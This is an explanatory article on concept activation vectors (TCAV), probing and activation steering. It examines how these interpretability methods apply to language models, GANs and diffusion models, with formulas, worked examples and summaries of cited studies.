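# Whether concept-based explanation methods work for large generative models

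## What is a concept-based explanation, and how does TCAV produce one?

A concept-based explanation explains a neural network's output in terms of properties that people can name and illustrate, such as "striped", "wheel" or "polite". Older methods rank the pixels, words or neurons that contributed to an output, so the reader has to work out what these have in common. The best-known concept-based method is Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. TCAV takes a trained image classifier, a concept that the user defines by example, and one of the classifier's categories. It returns the share of pictures in that category, from 0 to 1, for which a little more of the concept would raise the classifier's score for the category.

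Many of the models people now most want to understand generate images and text instead of classifying them. It is not obvious that TCAV and the many methods based on it still work for these models.

Researchers have not fully agreed on what a concept is. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (2024) defines it by default as any notion that natural language can describe, such as "fluffy ear". *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019) gives no strict definition but lists three properties a concept should have: an example of it should be meaningful on its own, its examples should resemble each other more than they resemble examples of other concepts, and it should matter to the prediction. The simplest of the three definitions is in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026), which treats a concept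 as a function that assigns every possible input a number from 0 (absent) to 1 (present).

TCAV treats a concept as whatever a set of example pictures has in common and a set of random pictures lacks. Anyone can therefore test any idea they can find pictures for. But Li warns in *Detecting Concepts*, a textbook chapter on the method, that abstract ideas such as "happiness" need many more examples than colours or textures do.

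### Activations and latent space

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it, combines them using weights learned in training, and outputs a new list. The list a layer computes for a given input is called that input's activation at that layer. Just as three numbers give a point in ordinary space, an activation of 2,000 numbers gives a point in a 2,000-dimensional space. The space of all possible activations at a layer is called that layer's latent space.

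Real latent spaces can be far larger than that. Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025), in *FastCAV*, count 100,352 dimensions after the last convolutional layer of ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, and up to 1,049,600 in the more recent EVA-02-L/14.

The individual numbers in such a list may not mean anything to a person. Kim and colleagues describe this problem using two vector spaces. The axes of the machine's space are pixels and neuron values, the axes of the human space are concepts, and an interpretation is a map from the first space to the second. They assumed that the simplest kind of map, a linear one, would work, with each concept corresponding to a direction in latent space. Earlier research gave this assumption some support by showing that a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, can often detect whether an input has a given property.

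### Why heatmaps left people wanting concepts

Before TCAV, people usually explained an image classifier with a saliency map, a heatmap laid over the picture. The classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each category. The simplest saliency map shows, for each pixel, how fast one category's logit changes when that pixel changes. The map is brightest where small changes affect the logit most.

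Such a map shows where in the picture the classifier is sensitive but not what it is sensitive to, as Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) point out in *Explaining Explainability*. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) observes that the texture of a dog's fur may distinguish a husky from a shih-tzu but be irrelevant to why the picture is classified as a dog rather than a cat. A heatmap that highlights the fur would not show which of these two distinctions it reflects. Each map also covers only one picture, so anyone who wants to know whether ears matter to the category "cat" has to inspect many maps and generalise by eye.

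A worse problem is that some maps hardly depend on the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the trained weights of several networks with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. A map that explains what a network has learned should then change a great deal, but maps from two popular techniques, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, did not change. In a second test, the researchers trained networks on shuffled labels, so that nothing linked the pictures to their categories, and Guided Backpropagation still marked plausible-looking parts of the image. Its maps also looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, a filter that uses no trained model.

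Plain gradients and ordinary GradCAM passed both tests, so the result counts against only some heatmap techniques. It is also no argument against gradients, which TCAV uses too. TCAV measures how the logit changes along a concept direction, while a saliency map measures how it changes with a pixel.

### TCAV step by step

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether stripes matter to a classifier's "zebra" category. She gathers a set of pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. The striped things need not be zebras, and their pictures need not come from the classifier's training data. The sets can be small. Kim and colleagues used 30 pictures per concept in one case, collected with a search engine, while Schmalwasser and colleagues recommend at least 60 after testing how the number of examples affects the result.

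She then picks a layer, runs both sets through the network and records that layer's activations. She does not retrain the network.

Next she fits a very small, separate model, a linear classifier, to the two groups of activations. Fitting searches for weights *w* and an offset *b* such that *w* · *a* + *b* is positive when *a* is the activation of a striped picture and negative when it is the activation of a random one. The points where this expression equals zero form a flat boundary through latent space, and *w* is perpendicular to that boundary, pointing towards the striped side. Scaled to length 1, *w* is the concept activation vector, or CAV.

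Nicolson and colleagues put the usual accuracy of these classifiers at 80 to 95 per cent. If accuracy is near chance, the layer does not represent stripes in a form that a linear classifier can detect. High accuracy shows that the layer does represent stripes, but not that they affect the network's output for "zebra". *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the classifier's accuracy, which shows whether the network encodes the concept, from concept sensitivity, which is meant to show whether the network uses it.

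To define the sensitivity, write *f*(*x*) for the activation of a zebra picture *x* at the chosen layer and *h* for the rest of the network, from that layer to the zebra logit. With *v* for the CAV, the sensitivity is the rate at which the logit changes when the activation takes a tiny step ε along *v*:

S(*x*) = lim (ε → 0) [ *h*(*f*(*x*) + ε*v*) − *h*(*f*(*x*)) ] / ε = ∇*h*(*f*(*x*)) · *v*

The gradient ∇*h* lists how fast the logit rises with each number in the activation. The dot product multiplies matching entries of the two lists and adds the products.

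For a two-dimensional example, suppose the gradient for one zebra picture is (0.4, −0.1) and the CAV is (0.6, 0.8). Then S = 0.4 × 0.6 + (−0.1) × 0.8 = 0.24 − 0.08 = 0.16, so a step of 0.01 along the stripe direction would raise the zebra logit by about 0.0016. The second term is negative, but the first outweighs it, and the picture counts as positive. S is positive whenever the angle between the gradient and the CAV is less than 90 degrees, and here it is about 67. A picture with the gradient (0.1, −0.4) would give 0.06 − 0.32 = −0.26 and count as negative. The step is taken in latent space, without editing the photograph, and the shifted activation may not match any photograph that could exist.

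The last step is to count votes over all the zebra pictures:

TCAV score = (number of zebra pictures with S > 0) / (number of zebra pictures)

If 87 of 100 zebra pictures have a positive sensitivity to stripes, the score is 0.87. Only the sign matters, so a sensitivity of 0.0001 counts as much as a sensitivity of 10, and a concept with a tiny but consistently positive effect gets a perfect score. A score of 0.87 therefore does not mean that stripes make up 87 per cent of the reason for the classification. Kim and colleagues mention that one could also use the magnitudes, but they kept to the sign because the result is easy to read for a whole category at once.

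There is a simpler way to get the direction, without a classifier. Average the activations of the striped pictures, average those of the random pictures, and subtract:

*v* = mean(striped) − mean(random)

With group means of (2.6, 3.8) and (2.0, 3.0), the difference is (0.6, 0.8), the same vector as in the example above. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, trace this estimator to a 2019 Cambridge dissertation by T. Martin. It is still used, for example in *ConEx* (2026), which builds heatmaps for individual concepts. Schmalwasser and colleagues use a close variant that subtracts the mean of all the pictures from the mean of the concept pictures. The resulting vector differs only in length. Across a range of image models, they found this variant about 46 times faster on average than the usual linear classifier. The directions from the two methods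 had a cosine similarity of roughly 0.8 to 0.9, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular.

That is close but not exact, because a linear classifier is trained to separate two groups, which is a slightly different task from pointing from one to the other. Suppose the pictures also vary a lot in brightness, and that brightness changes the activations along a line that partly overlaps with the stripe direction. Tilting the classifier's normal away from that line separates the groups better, but the normal then no longer points from "unstriped" to "striped". Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Navigating Neural Space* with artificial concepts, such as a timestamp added to photographs of skin lesions, for which they could compute the true direction by comparing the same image with and without the concept. The difference of means lay closer to the true direction at every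 layer they tried, but the classifier was better at telling the groups apart, and so at detecting the concept. The difference of means seems the better choice for moving along the concept direction, as both the sensitivity formula and steering (adding the direction to activations while a model generates) do.

The analyst can also replace the random pictures with pictures of rival concepts, such as dotted and meshed textures. The resulting direction, a relative CAV, points from those textures to stripes. Kim and colleagues used relative CAVs in many of their experiments because related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, tend to have overlapping directions, and comparing them makes the difference clearer. A high score then means only that stripes raise the zebra logit relative to dots and meshes.

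### What a score of 0.5 means

Any two sets of pictures yield a CAV, even two picked at random. A score from a single CAV is therefore weak evidence, so Kim and colleagues added a significance test. They keep the same concept pictures, draw new random pictures, train a new CAV and compute its score, typically 500 times. They then use a two-sided t-test, corrected for testing multiple hypotheses, to check whether the average score differs from 0.5 by more than the variation between runs would explain. They discard concepts that fail. In one layer of GoogLeNet, a standard image classifier, the concept "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed the test.

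Li describes a variant that compares the concept's scores with scores from CAVs built only from random pictures. His example uses ten random sets of 50 pictures each. For the category "zebra", the concepts "striped" and "zigzagged" pass and "dotted" fails.

Random directions score 0.5 on average because a meaningless direction is as likely to point up the gradient as down it. In the last hidden layer of a typical classifier, however, the logit is a weighted sum of the activation, so the gradient is the same for every picture. The derivative along a given direction then has the same sign for every picture, and any direction not exactly perpendicular to the gradient scores either 0 or 1, even if it is meaningless. A perfect score from one run at such a layer therefore can't show that a direction is meaningful. Repeated runs can distinguish a stripe direction, which should score 1 nearly every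 time, from a random one, which scores 1 about half the time.

A score near 1 means that the concept consistently pushes towards the category, a score near 0 means that it consistently pushes away, and a score near 0.5 means that it has no consistent effect. The individual effects can still be large, since a concept that strongly helps half the pictures and strongly hurts the other half also scores 0.5. The formula counts a sensitivity of exactly zero as if it were negative, so, as Schnoor and colleagues note, a network that ignores the concept altogether would score 0, as if the concept consistently pushed away from the category.

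With hundreds of runs, an average score only slightly off 0.5 can also pass the test for statistical significance. Wenkmann and Garreau warn that one run of an analysis may give 0.7 and the next run of the same analysis 0.5.

### The original evidence

Kim and colleagues first checked that their directions matched the intended concepts. They sorted pictures by how closely the activations lined up with a CAV. When they sorted pictures of stripes by a "CEO" direction, pinstripes ranked highest. They then ran TCAV on GoogLeNet and Inception V3, two widely used classifiers at the time. The concept "red" mattered for classifying fire engines, "striped" for zebras and "Siberian husky" for dogsleds. More troublingly, "female" was highly relevant to the category "apron", though nobody had trained the network on gender labels.

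Results like these are encouraging, but they mostly match what people already believed, and an explanation can be plausible without being faithful to what the model computes. So the researchers built a test for which they roughly knew the right answer. They took pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption into each one. In one version of the data, every caption named the right category, while in others, random words replaced some or all of the correct captions. They trained four networks, each with a different share of wrong captions. A network could in principle learn to classify using the picture, the caption or both.

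To find out which, they tested each network on pictures without captions. If a network stayed accurate, it must have learned to use the picture. They then computed TCAV scores for two concepts per category. The image concept was learned from pictures of the category, and the caption concept was learned from pictures with the caption intact and all the other pixels shuffled. For cabs, accuracy without captions and the image concept's score were both high in all four networks. For cucumbers, both rose as the captions became less reliable.

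This is the best evidence in the original paper, since it compares the method with something other than the analyst's expectations. But it covers only four networks, a handful of categories and two very distinct concepts. The ground truth is also approximate, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. A network that recognises a cab without a caption can clearly use the picture, but it may still have relied on the caption when both were present.

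Kim and colleagues also used two of the four networks to compare TCAV with saliency maps, one trained with fully reliable captions and one with fully random ones. They tested two kinds of saliency map with 50 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant did six tasks on one network. In each task, they saw four pictures with their saliency maps, rated on a ten-point scale how important the picture and the caption were to the model, and said how confident they were.

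Using the maps, people picked the more important of the two concepts 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In more than half of the conditions, they either saw no significant difference or picked the wrong concept. They were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

The result is especially damaging to heatmaps because the task suited them. The caption and object occupied different parts of the picture, so knowing where the network was sensitive should have been enough. The result is weaker evidence for TCAV, because no participants worked from TCAV scores. The study compared participants' readings of heatmaps with scores that the researchers computed and interpreted themselves.

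The third piece of evidence came from a model that graded the severity of diabetic retinopathy, a treatable eye disease that can cause blindness, from photographs of the retina on a scale from 0 to 4. Doctors assign these grades by looking for signs such as microaneurysms or scars from laser treatment. For grade 4, the most severe, TCAV gave high scores to the signs doctors use and a low score to one they do not. For grade 1, it gave a fairly high score to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with grade 2, and the model often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. The doctor the researchers consulted said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less weight at grade 1.

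This example illustrates the method's purpose well because the score pointed to a plausible source of a real error. But it involved only one model and one expert, and nobody changed the model to see whether the error would go away.

Every model in these experiments was a classifier, and the formulas depend on classes because the sensitivity is the gradient of a class logit and the score is a share of the pictures in a class. Kim and colleagues suggested applying TCAV to audio, video and other sequences in future work, but still for classification. A generative model may have no classes, and how it differs from a classifier depends on the type of model.

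### Four kinds of generative model

An autoencoder consists of two networks trained together. The encoder turns an input into a code, usually a much shorter list of numbers, and the decoder uses the code to produce an approximation of the input. Training minimises the reconstruction error, which is the difference between the input and this approximation. Training a variational autoencoder also pushes the codes towards a simple random distribution, so that one can produce a new picture by drawing a code at random and decoding it. An autoencoder can also take a network's activation as its input. Kůr and colleagues describe automatic concept-discovery methods as autoencoders of this kind, with a list of concepts as the code.

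A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers, called a code, into a picture, and the discriminator, an ordinary classifier, learns to distinguish generated pictures from real ones. After training, only the generator is needed. A GAN's latent space is usually the space of these input codes. A standard GAN has no encoder, so finding a code for a real photograph requires searching for one that reproduces it.

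A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, engineers add varying amounts of random noise to pictures, and the network learns to predict what they added. It then generates a picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at each of many steps, often guided by a text prompt. Many diffusion models use a U-Net, a network that shrinks the picture to a coarse grid and then expands it again. Researchers call the space of activations at its narrowest layer h-space. Because the network runs once per step, generating one picture produces a separate set of activations at each step.

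An autoregressive language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, selects a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Most such models are transformers, which keep a vector for each token, called the residual stream, to which each layer adds its output. A single step is much like classification with the vocabulary as the list of categories, so one could compute a concept sensitivity for any next token, but the model has no logit for whether a finished paragraph is "polite" or "formal".

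## What has to change when the model generates instead of classifying?

TCAV works on any network whose output can be reduced to a single number. The sensitivity formula takes the gradient of that number, which need not be a class logit. *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* (2026), for example, applies the formula to systems that grade language learners' speech. The sensitivity is then the rate at which the predicted grade changes along a direction for, say, the speaker's gender or first language.

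A language model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary at every position, and a diffusion model predicts a grid of noise at every step. The analyst has to pick or construct one number from these outputs, and that choice determines what the result is about.

She can avoid the choice by training a new classifier on the generator's activations and explaining the classifier instead. *Scalable and Explainable Learner-Video Interaction Prediction using Multimodal Large Language Models* (Glandorf, Fawzi and Käser, 2026) ran 20-second pieces of lecture video through several large models, one with 32 billion parameters. It trained a classifier with 7 million parameters on the activations to predict where students pause, skip or rewind, then applied TCAV to the classifier's logit. This is a sensible use of TCAV, but because it explains only the small classifier, it can't explain why the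 large model would write one sentence and not another.

### Choosing the number

The simplest replacement for a class logit is the log-probability of one next token. A language model turns its logits *z* into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total, so the log-probability of token *y* is

log *p*(*y*) = *z*ᵧ − log Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

A concept can make "she" more likely by raising the logit of "she" or by lowering the logits of other words, and you can't tell which from the log-probability alone. The log-probability of "she" also covers only that one word. If a concept makes the model write "Maria" instead of "she", its effect is counted as negative, even though the sentence still refers to a woman.

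For a longer continuation, the analyst adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) uses a similar sum over the tokens of a class label. The sum suits short, fixed answers, but a free answer can be worded in thousands of ways, each with a tiny probability. A concept may lower the probability of one wording, such as "the patient is probably fine", just by raising that of another, such as "the patient is likely fine".

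A log-odds contrast compares two continuations. For two single tokens, it is the difference between their logits, because the total in the formula above cancels. Anything that affects both logits equally, such as a general push towards pronouns, cancels too. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) uses contrasts of this kind. It compares a true answer with the best false one for truthfulness, and positive words with negative words for sentiment. But a contrast does not show whether the model is likely to write either option. The odds of "she" over "he" can double while the two words together have a probability of only 0.1 per cent.

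A contrast can also cover a whole family of words, or the analyst can add up the family's probabilities. Shafran and Geva (2026) add up the probabilities in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, using tokens such as "cannot" and "won't" to represent refusal. They select the tokens automatically, keeping those that occur in texts with the concept and never in texts without it. This approach works less well for irony or politeness, which depend on how ordinary words are combined. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) also treat concepts as sets of tokens in their theory in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, but concede that abstract concepts rarely correspond to well-defined sets.

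The last option is to let the model finish and have an outside classifier score the result. *Controlling Large Language Models Through Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) scores text with Perspective API, an online toxicity classifier, while Taimeskhanov and colleagues use a second language model to judge whether the concept is present. Scoring the finished output comes closest to measuring what people usually care about, but the classifier's mistakes become part of the explanation. If it gives too much weight to swear words, a direction that only removes swearing will appear to remove hostility. The score also does not show which token or denoising step made the difference.

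There is a mathematical problem as well. When a model samples a token, a tiny change in an activation usually leaves the choice as it was and occasionally switches it to another word, so the score of a single finished text has no useful derivative. The average score over all the texts the model might write does have one. If *g*(*Y*) is the score of text *Y*, and α measures how far the activation has moved along the concept direction, then

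d/dα E[*g*(*Y*)] = E[ *g*(*Y*) · d log *P*(*Y*)/dα ]

One can estimate how moving the activation changes the average score by sampling many texts and weighting each text's score by how fast the move raises that text's log-probability. This estimate is noisy, and it is usually simpler to move the activation by a noticeable amount and compare the scores before and after.

### Many tokens, many steps

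An image classifier produces one activation per image at a chosen layer. A language model with 32 layers that processes a 100-token prompt computes 3,200 residual-stream vectors before it generates any text, and the analyst has to decide which of them to use.

Researchers differ in which token positions they use. Sadeghi and Becker read the activation at the last token of a text, while Taimeskhanov and colleagues average over all the tokens. Shafran and Geva use the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is" to test how pushing the activation along a "green" direction affects the probability that the next word is "green". The push has a 3.2 times larger first-order effect at the word "green", seven positions before the final one, than at the final position, even though the output is in general more than three times as sensitive to changes at the final position as to changes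 at earlier ones. An analyst who tested only the last token would have underestimated the concept's influence.

The choice of layer also matters. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft et al., 2026) found that adding a concept direction typically changed a model's behaviour at only one or a few layers. A null result at a single layer is therefore weak evidence that the model does not use the concept.

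An activation also affects tokens that the model has yet to write. To account for this, Shafran and Geva sum the derivatives at successive positions, stopping after nine because for most concepts the total hardly grows after that. But each derivative holds the intervening text fixed, while during generation a changed word becomes part of the context for everything after it. If a concept makes a model begin its answer with "Sorry", most of the effect on the rest of the answer comes through that word, and derivatives computed on the original text don't include that effect.

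Diffusion models raise the same problem with steps instead of tokens. Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, computed which directions in h-space, the activations of the U-Net's narrowest layer, most change the predicted image. They got a different set at every denoising step. A concept direction for a diffusion model is therefore either a list of vectors, one per step, or a single vector that the analyst chooses to reuse. H-space also doesn't determine the whole picture, because a U-Net has connections that bypass its narrowest layer, and a sensitivity measured in h-space can't account for what passes through those connections. When Haas and colleagues swapped the h-space activations of two pictures and kept all the random noise the same, features such as gender swapped but the backgrounds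 stayed.

Finally, generation is usually random. In a diffusion model, the analyst can reuse the same noise or choose a sampling method that adds none after the start, so two runs differ only in the concept. In a language model, the analyst can calculate the probabilities of given tokens exactly but has to estimate properties of finished texts from samples. If half of a model's answers are polite, an estimate from 32 answers has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, enough to hide a modest effect. Taimeskhanov and colleagues add that a concept's words can become many times more likely and still be too rare to appear in a sample.

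### Steering is a finite version of the derivative

Steering means adding a multiple of a concept direction to an activation and letting the model continue from there:

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

Here *h* is the original activation, *v* is the concept direction and α is the strength of the push. A negative α pushes away from the concept. If *m* is the number the analyst has chosen to explain, the effect of steering is *m*(*h* + α*v*) − *m*(*h*). Dividing this by α and letting α shrink to zero gives exactly the concept sensitivity S that Kim and colleagues defined, with *m* in place of the class logit. For small α, then,

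*m*(*h* + α*v*) − *m*(*h*) ≈ α · S

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the same approximation for all the logits at once. The new logits are roughly the old ones plus α*Jv*, where the Jacobian *J* is the table of rates at which each logit changes with each number in the activation.

Suppose a language model has read "After the shift ended," and *m* is the log-odds of "she" over "he" as the next word. An analyst learns a "nursing" direction from sentences about nurses and sentences about other jobs, and finds that the sensitivity of *m* to this direction is 0.3 per unit. With α = 2, the predicted change in log-odds is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, which multiplies the odds by e^0.6, or about 1.8. This would raise the share of "she" in the two words' combined probability from 50 per cent to about 65 per cent, or from 1 per cent to about 1.8 per cent. TCAV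 would record only that the sensitivity is positive.

Turning this into a TCAV score requires a set of inputs to count over. A generator has no categories to supply them, so the analyst has to choose the prompts, and a score of 0.9 on sentences about hospitals may not hold for sentences about football. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), a thesis, reports the share of inputs on which steering moves the logit difference the wrong way. Ignoring ties, one minus that share is a TCAV score that uses a finite steering change instead of the derivative.

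### Why the measured change may not be 0.6

The prediction assumes that the sensitivity stays at 0.3 all the way from *h* to *h* + 2*v*. The exact effect adds up the sensitivities along that path, which can vary because the layers above are not linear. Bigelow and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it would say certain things, such as statements typical of a psychopath, and measured how steering changed the odds of the answer that fitted the trait. That answer was "Yes" for half the statements and "No" for the other half. On average, its log-odds rose roughly in a straight line with α, but only between −3 and 3 for psychopathy and two similar traits, and over a range half as wide for two personas built around moral nihilism.

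The log-odds cannot keep changing linearly with α when α is very large. Transformers rescale the residual stream before they compute the logits, so a very large α*v* makes everything else in the stream negligible. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the logits then approach fixed values that depend on *v* but not on the prompt. In the nursing example, α = 20 would probably not change the log-odds by 6.

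Whether a push is large depends on the model. Sadeghi and Becker measured how much activations vary among texts that share a label. The average variance per dimension was about 0.01 in a Llama model and 4,000 to 7,000 in a Gemma model. The same α could be a huge push in the Llama model and imperceptible in the Gemma model, so they set the strength as a fraction of the activation's length.

As the steering strength α grows, probabilities stop changing linearly sooner than log-odds do. Taimeskhanov and colleagues show in a simplified model, and confirm in real ones, that the probability of most individual tokens rises to a peak and then falls as a few other tokens become more likely. Someone who tracked only the word "joyful" might wrongly conclude that strong steering towards joy had stopped working, when the model had become more likely to produce "happiness" instead.

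Context matters as well. Shafran and Geva show that when *P* is the total probability of a concept's words, its rate of change along *v* is a product of three factors:

d*P*/dα = σ(*Jv*) · √(*P*(1 − *P*)) · corr(*r*, *Jv*)

The first factor is the spread of the logit changes that the push causes. The second is small when the concept's words are very unlikely or already almost certain. The third is the correlation between *r*, which is 1 for the concept's tokens and 0 for all others, and how much the push raises each token's logit. All three weight each token by its probability.

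They then steered four language models on 16,000 passages of web text and compared contexts where each factor was high with contexts where it was low. A low first factor cut the effect by 84 per cent and a low second factor by 95 per cent, while a low correlation could make steering suppress the concept. So a sensitivity of 0.3, whether measured on one prompt or averaged over many, may poorly predict the sensitivity on the next prompt. The second factor also depends partly on which output measure is used, since log-odds do not flatten out in the same way when a word is rare.

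The simplest reason for a mismatch is that the two procedures often differ in the number of positions involved as well as the size of the step. The 0.3 comes from one activation at one position, whereas steering often adds the vector at every position of the prompt, or again for each new token, and the effects accumulate.

A finite push also has side effects that the derivative does not measure. In the simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, the average error in predicting the next token grows with α², so its slope at α = 0 is zero and a tiny push barely raises the error. A larger push always makes the predictions worse. Sadeghi and Becker therefore compare directions at the same level of side effects, measured by how much the model's predictions change on unrelated sentences, so that a direction doesn't look effective only because it disturbed the model more.

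### Readable, sensitive and steerable

Three different claims about a concept such as nursing are easy to confuse: that it can be read from the activations, that the output is locally sensitive to it, and that adding it changes what the model generates.

To show that a concept is readable, researchers need a probe that does well on examples it was not trained on, and some evidence that the probe is not detecting something that merely accompanies the concept. To show sensitivity, they need the derivative of a specified output along the concept's direction, compared with the derivatives along random directions. To show steerability, they need to push the activations a finite distance along the concept's direction and measure how the output changes. The fair comparison is a push in a random direction with an equal side effect.

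Sadeghi and Becker tested how far readability and steerability go together. They took three language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters and built a series of directions of the form

*w* ∝ (Σ + λ*I*)⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₀)

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the mean activations with and without the concept, Σ describes how activations vary within each group, and *I* is the identity matrix. A small λ corrects strongly for that variation, and a very large λ leaves the plain difference of means. They used every direction both as a probe and for steering.

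The direction that best detects a concept is rarely the best one for steering, but how much this matters depends on the concept. The best probes ranked a text with the concept above one without it 96 to 98 per cent of the time, compared with 60 to 89 per cent for the difference of means. Yet steering worked best nearer the difference of means in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. For truthfulness, the best probe moved the model's preference for true answers only 21 to 64 per cent as far as the difference of means did. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well.

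Shafran and Geva offer a likely reason. In the models they studied, the output was sensitive mainly to the equivalent of roughly 23 to 47 directions, about 1 per cent of the dimensions of the residual stream. A probe will use any direction that helps it predict the label, including ones that hardly affect the output. When they retrained their probes using only influential directions, the median improvement in steering ranged from 17 to 118 per cent across the models, while detection accuracy fell only from 93.8 to 90.4 per cent. This is good evidence that much of what lets a probe detect a concept can have little to do with the output. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) also reports that steering has no effect on some concepts that are present in the activations but not aligned with the output.

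An output can also be sensitive to a concept without being noticeably steerable. A direction may sharply raise the log-odds of a very rare word without the model ever writing it. As long as the text stayed fluent, about 94.5 per cent of the probability that Shafran and Geva's pushes added went to tokens that were already among the most likely 2.5 per cent.

Very different directions can steer a model equally well, so successful steering also does not identify a unique concept direction. If *Jn* is close to zero for some vector *n*, then *v* and *v* + *n* have almost the same first-order effect. There are many such vectors because so few directions are influential.

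None of the three claims on its own explains an ordinary output. Suppose the model, without steering, writes "she" after a sentence about a nurse. A probe may find the concept of nursing in the activations even if the model did not use it. The sensitivity describes what would happen if the concept were slightly stronger, not what effect it had at its actual strength. Steering produces a different output, and the model may have produced the original one in another way.

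An explanation also needs the amount of the concept that was present. If the activation lies 1.5 units further along the nursing direction than it does for a comparable neutral prompt, the first-order estimate of nursing's contribution is 1.5 × 0.3 = 0.45, which multiplies the odds of "she" by about 1.6. The analyst can check this by removing the excess. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) steers with a formula that would do this:

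*h*′ = *h* + (*T* − *v* · *h*)*v*

This sets the activation's position along *v* to a chosen value *T*, here its value for the neutral prompt. If the odds then fall by a factor of about 1.6, and equally large changes along random directions have much less effect, the direction probably contributed to that particular "she". The size of the contribution still depends on which prompt she treats as neutral. If most of the nurses in her example sentences were women, the direction may encode gender as well as nursing, and she would attribute to nursing an effect that came from gender.

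## What have concept directions shown inside image generators?

Researchers found concept directions in image generators before TCAV existed, and used them mainly to edit pictures. In 2016, Radford and colleagues showed that adding and subtracting a GAN's input codes could add and remove visible properties of its pictures. Later, as Haas and colleagues recount, Shen and colleagues (2020) applied essentially the CAV method to the input codes of generated faces, which another classifier had labelled by pose, age and gender. Härkönen and colleagues used no labels. They computed the principal components of many random codes, which are the directions along which the codes vary most, and looked at how each one changed the picture.

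None of this work needed a concept sensitivity. The researchers added a vector and looked at the result.

### A latent space of eight numbers

*Concept Activation Vectors for Generating User-Defined 3D Shapes* (Druc, Balu and colleagues, 2022) applied CAVs to a small autoencoder trained on three quarters of a collection of 1,165 car shapes. Each shape was a cloud of 6,146 points, or 18,438 coordinates, which the encoder compressed to 8 numbers. The researchers hand-picked nine cars each for the concepts "sport" and "sedan". For boxiness and curviness, they generated 30 random cuboids and 30 random ellipsoids, although the autoencoder had been trained only on cars. Where a concept needed a contrast, they used 50 random shapes from the collection.

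Moving a car's code along a CAV and decoding it produced new cars that looked as the researchers had hoped. A "sport" direction learned by contrasting sports cars with sedans gave wider, larger sports cars than one learned by contrasting them with random cars. The researchers judged all this by eye and did not measure how often a shape gained the intended property. The small example sets also made the directions unstable. When the researchers ranked the cars by their first "sport" direction, the top results overlapped with those for "ellipsoids", and retraining the CAV gave better results.

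A second experiment shows how a direction can capture other features besides its concept. The researchers generated ellipsoids with bumps of different heights and learned a "high bump" direction. When the ellipsoids all had the same proportions, moving along this direction changed the bump's height and little else. When the proportions also varied, the researchers had to contrast the high-bump shapes with low-bump shapes instead of random ones to change the bump without changing the rest of the shape.

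The researchers also wrote a TCAV formula for the decoder. It gives a separate score for every output coordinate, which is the share of cars for which the concept moves one point in the positive direction along one axis. They considered these 18,438 scores uninteresting, and instead computed TCAV scores for a second network, which they trained to predict a car's air resistance from its 8-number code. In this network, boxy concepts tended to raise the predicted air resistance more than streamlined ones, as expected. The comparison of sports cars with sedans gave an unexpected result, and the researchers could not tell whether sedans are more aerodynamic than they had assumed or the model represented the concept poorly. The significance test could not settle the question, because every direction had passed it.

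Druc and colleagues expected CAVs to be even more valuable in generators with many latent dimensions. Eight dimensions can't test that.

### The narrow middle of a diffusion model

A diffusion model has no obvious equivalent of the 8-number code. *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces* (2025) lists several candidates, including the encoded text prompt, the compressed picture that some models denoise and then decode into pixels, and the network's internal activations, which change at every denoising step. Much of the work on concept directions uses h-space, the activations at the U-Net's narrowest layer, which Kwon and colleagues proposed as a latent space in 2023.

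In the face model that Haas and colleagues studied, a picture enters the U-Net as 3 × 256 × 256 = 196,608 numbers. The following layers shrink the grid and keep more numbers at each position. The narrowest layer has 512 numbers at each of 8 × 8 positions, or 32,768 in total. Fifty denoising steps would produce about 1.6 million h-space numbers for one picture.

The h-space is roughly linear in three ways, which Kwon and colleagues reported and Haas and colleagues summarise. The same vector has the same effect on different pictures, a larger multiple of it has a stronger effect, and the sum of two vectors produces both changes.

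Consistency across steps is harder to establish. Haas and colleagues computed a direction at one step, added it at every step and got a meaningful change. But in *SCALEX*, Zeng, Chen and Wong (2025) describe the activations that a prompt produces during ordinary generation as noisy and highly dependent on the step. Early steps influence coarse features, and later ones influence fine detail. Adding a fixed vector can therefore have a consistent effect, which is enough for editing, even when no fixed vector can reliably detect the concept at every step or measure how much of it was present.

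### Finding directions in a face model

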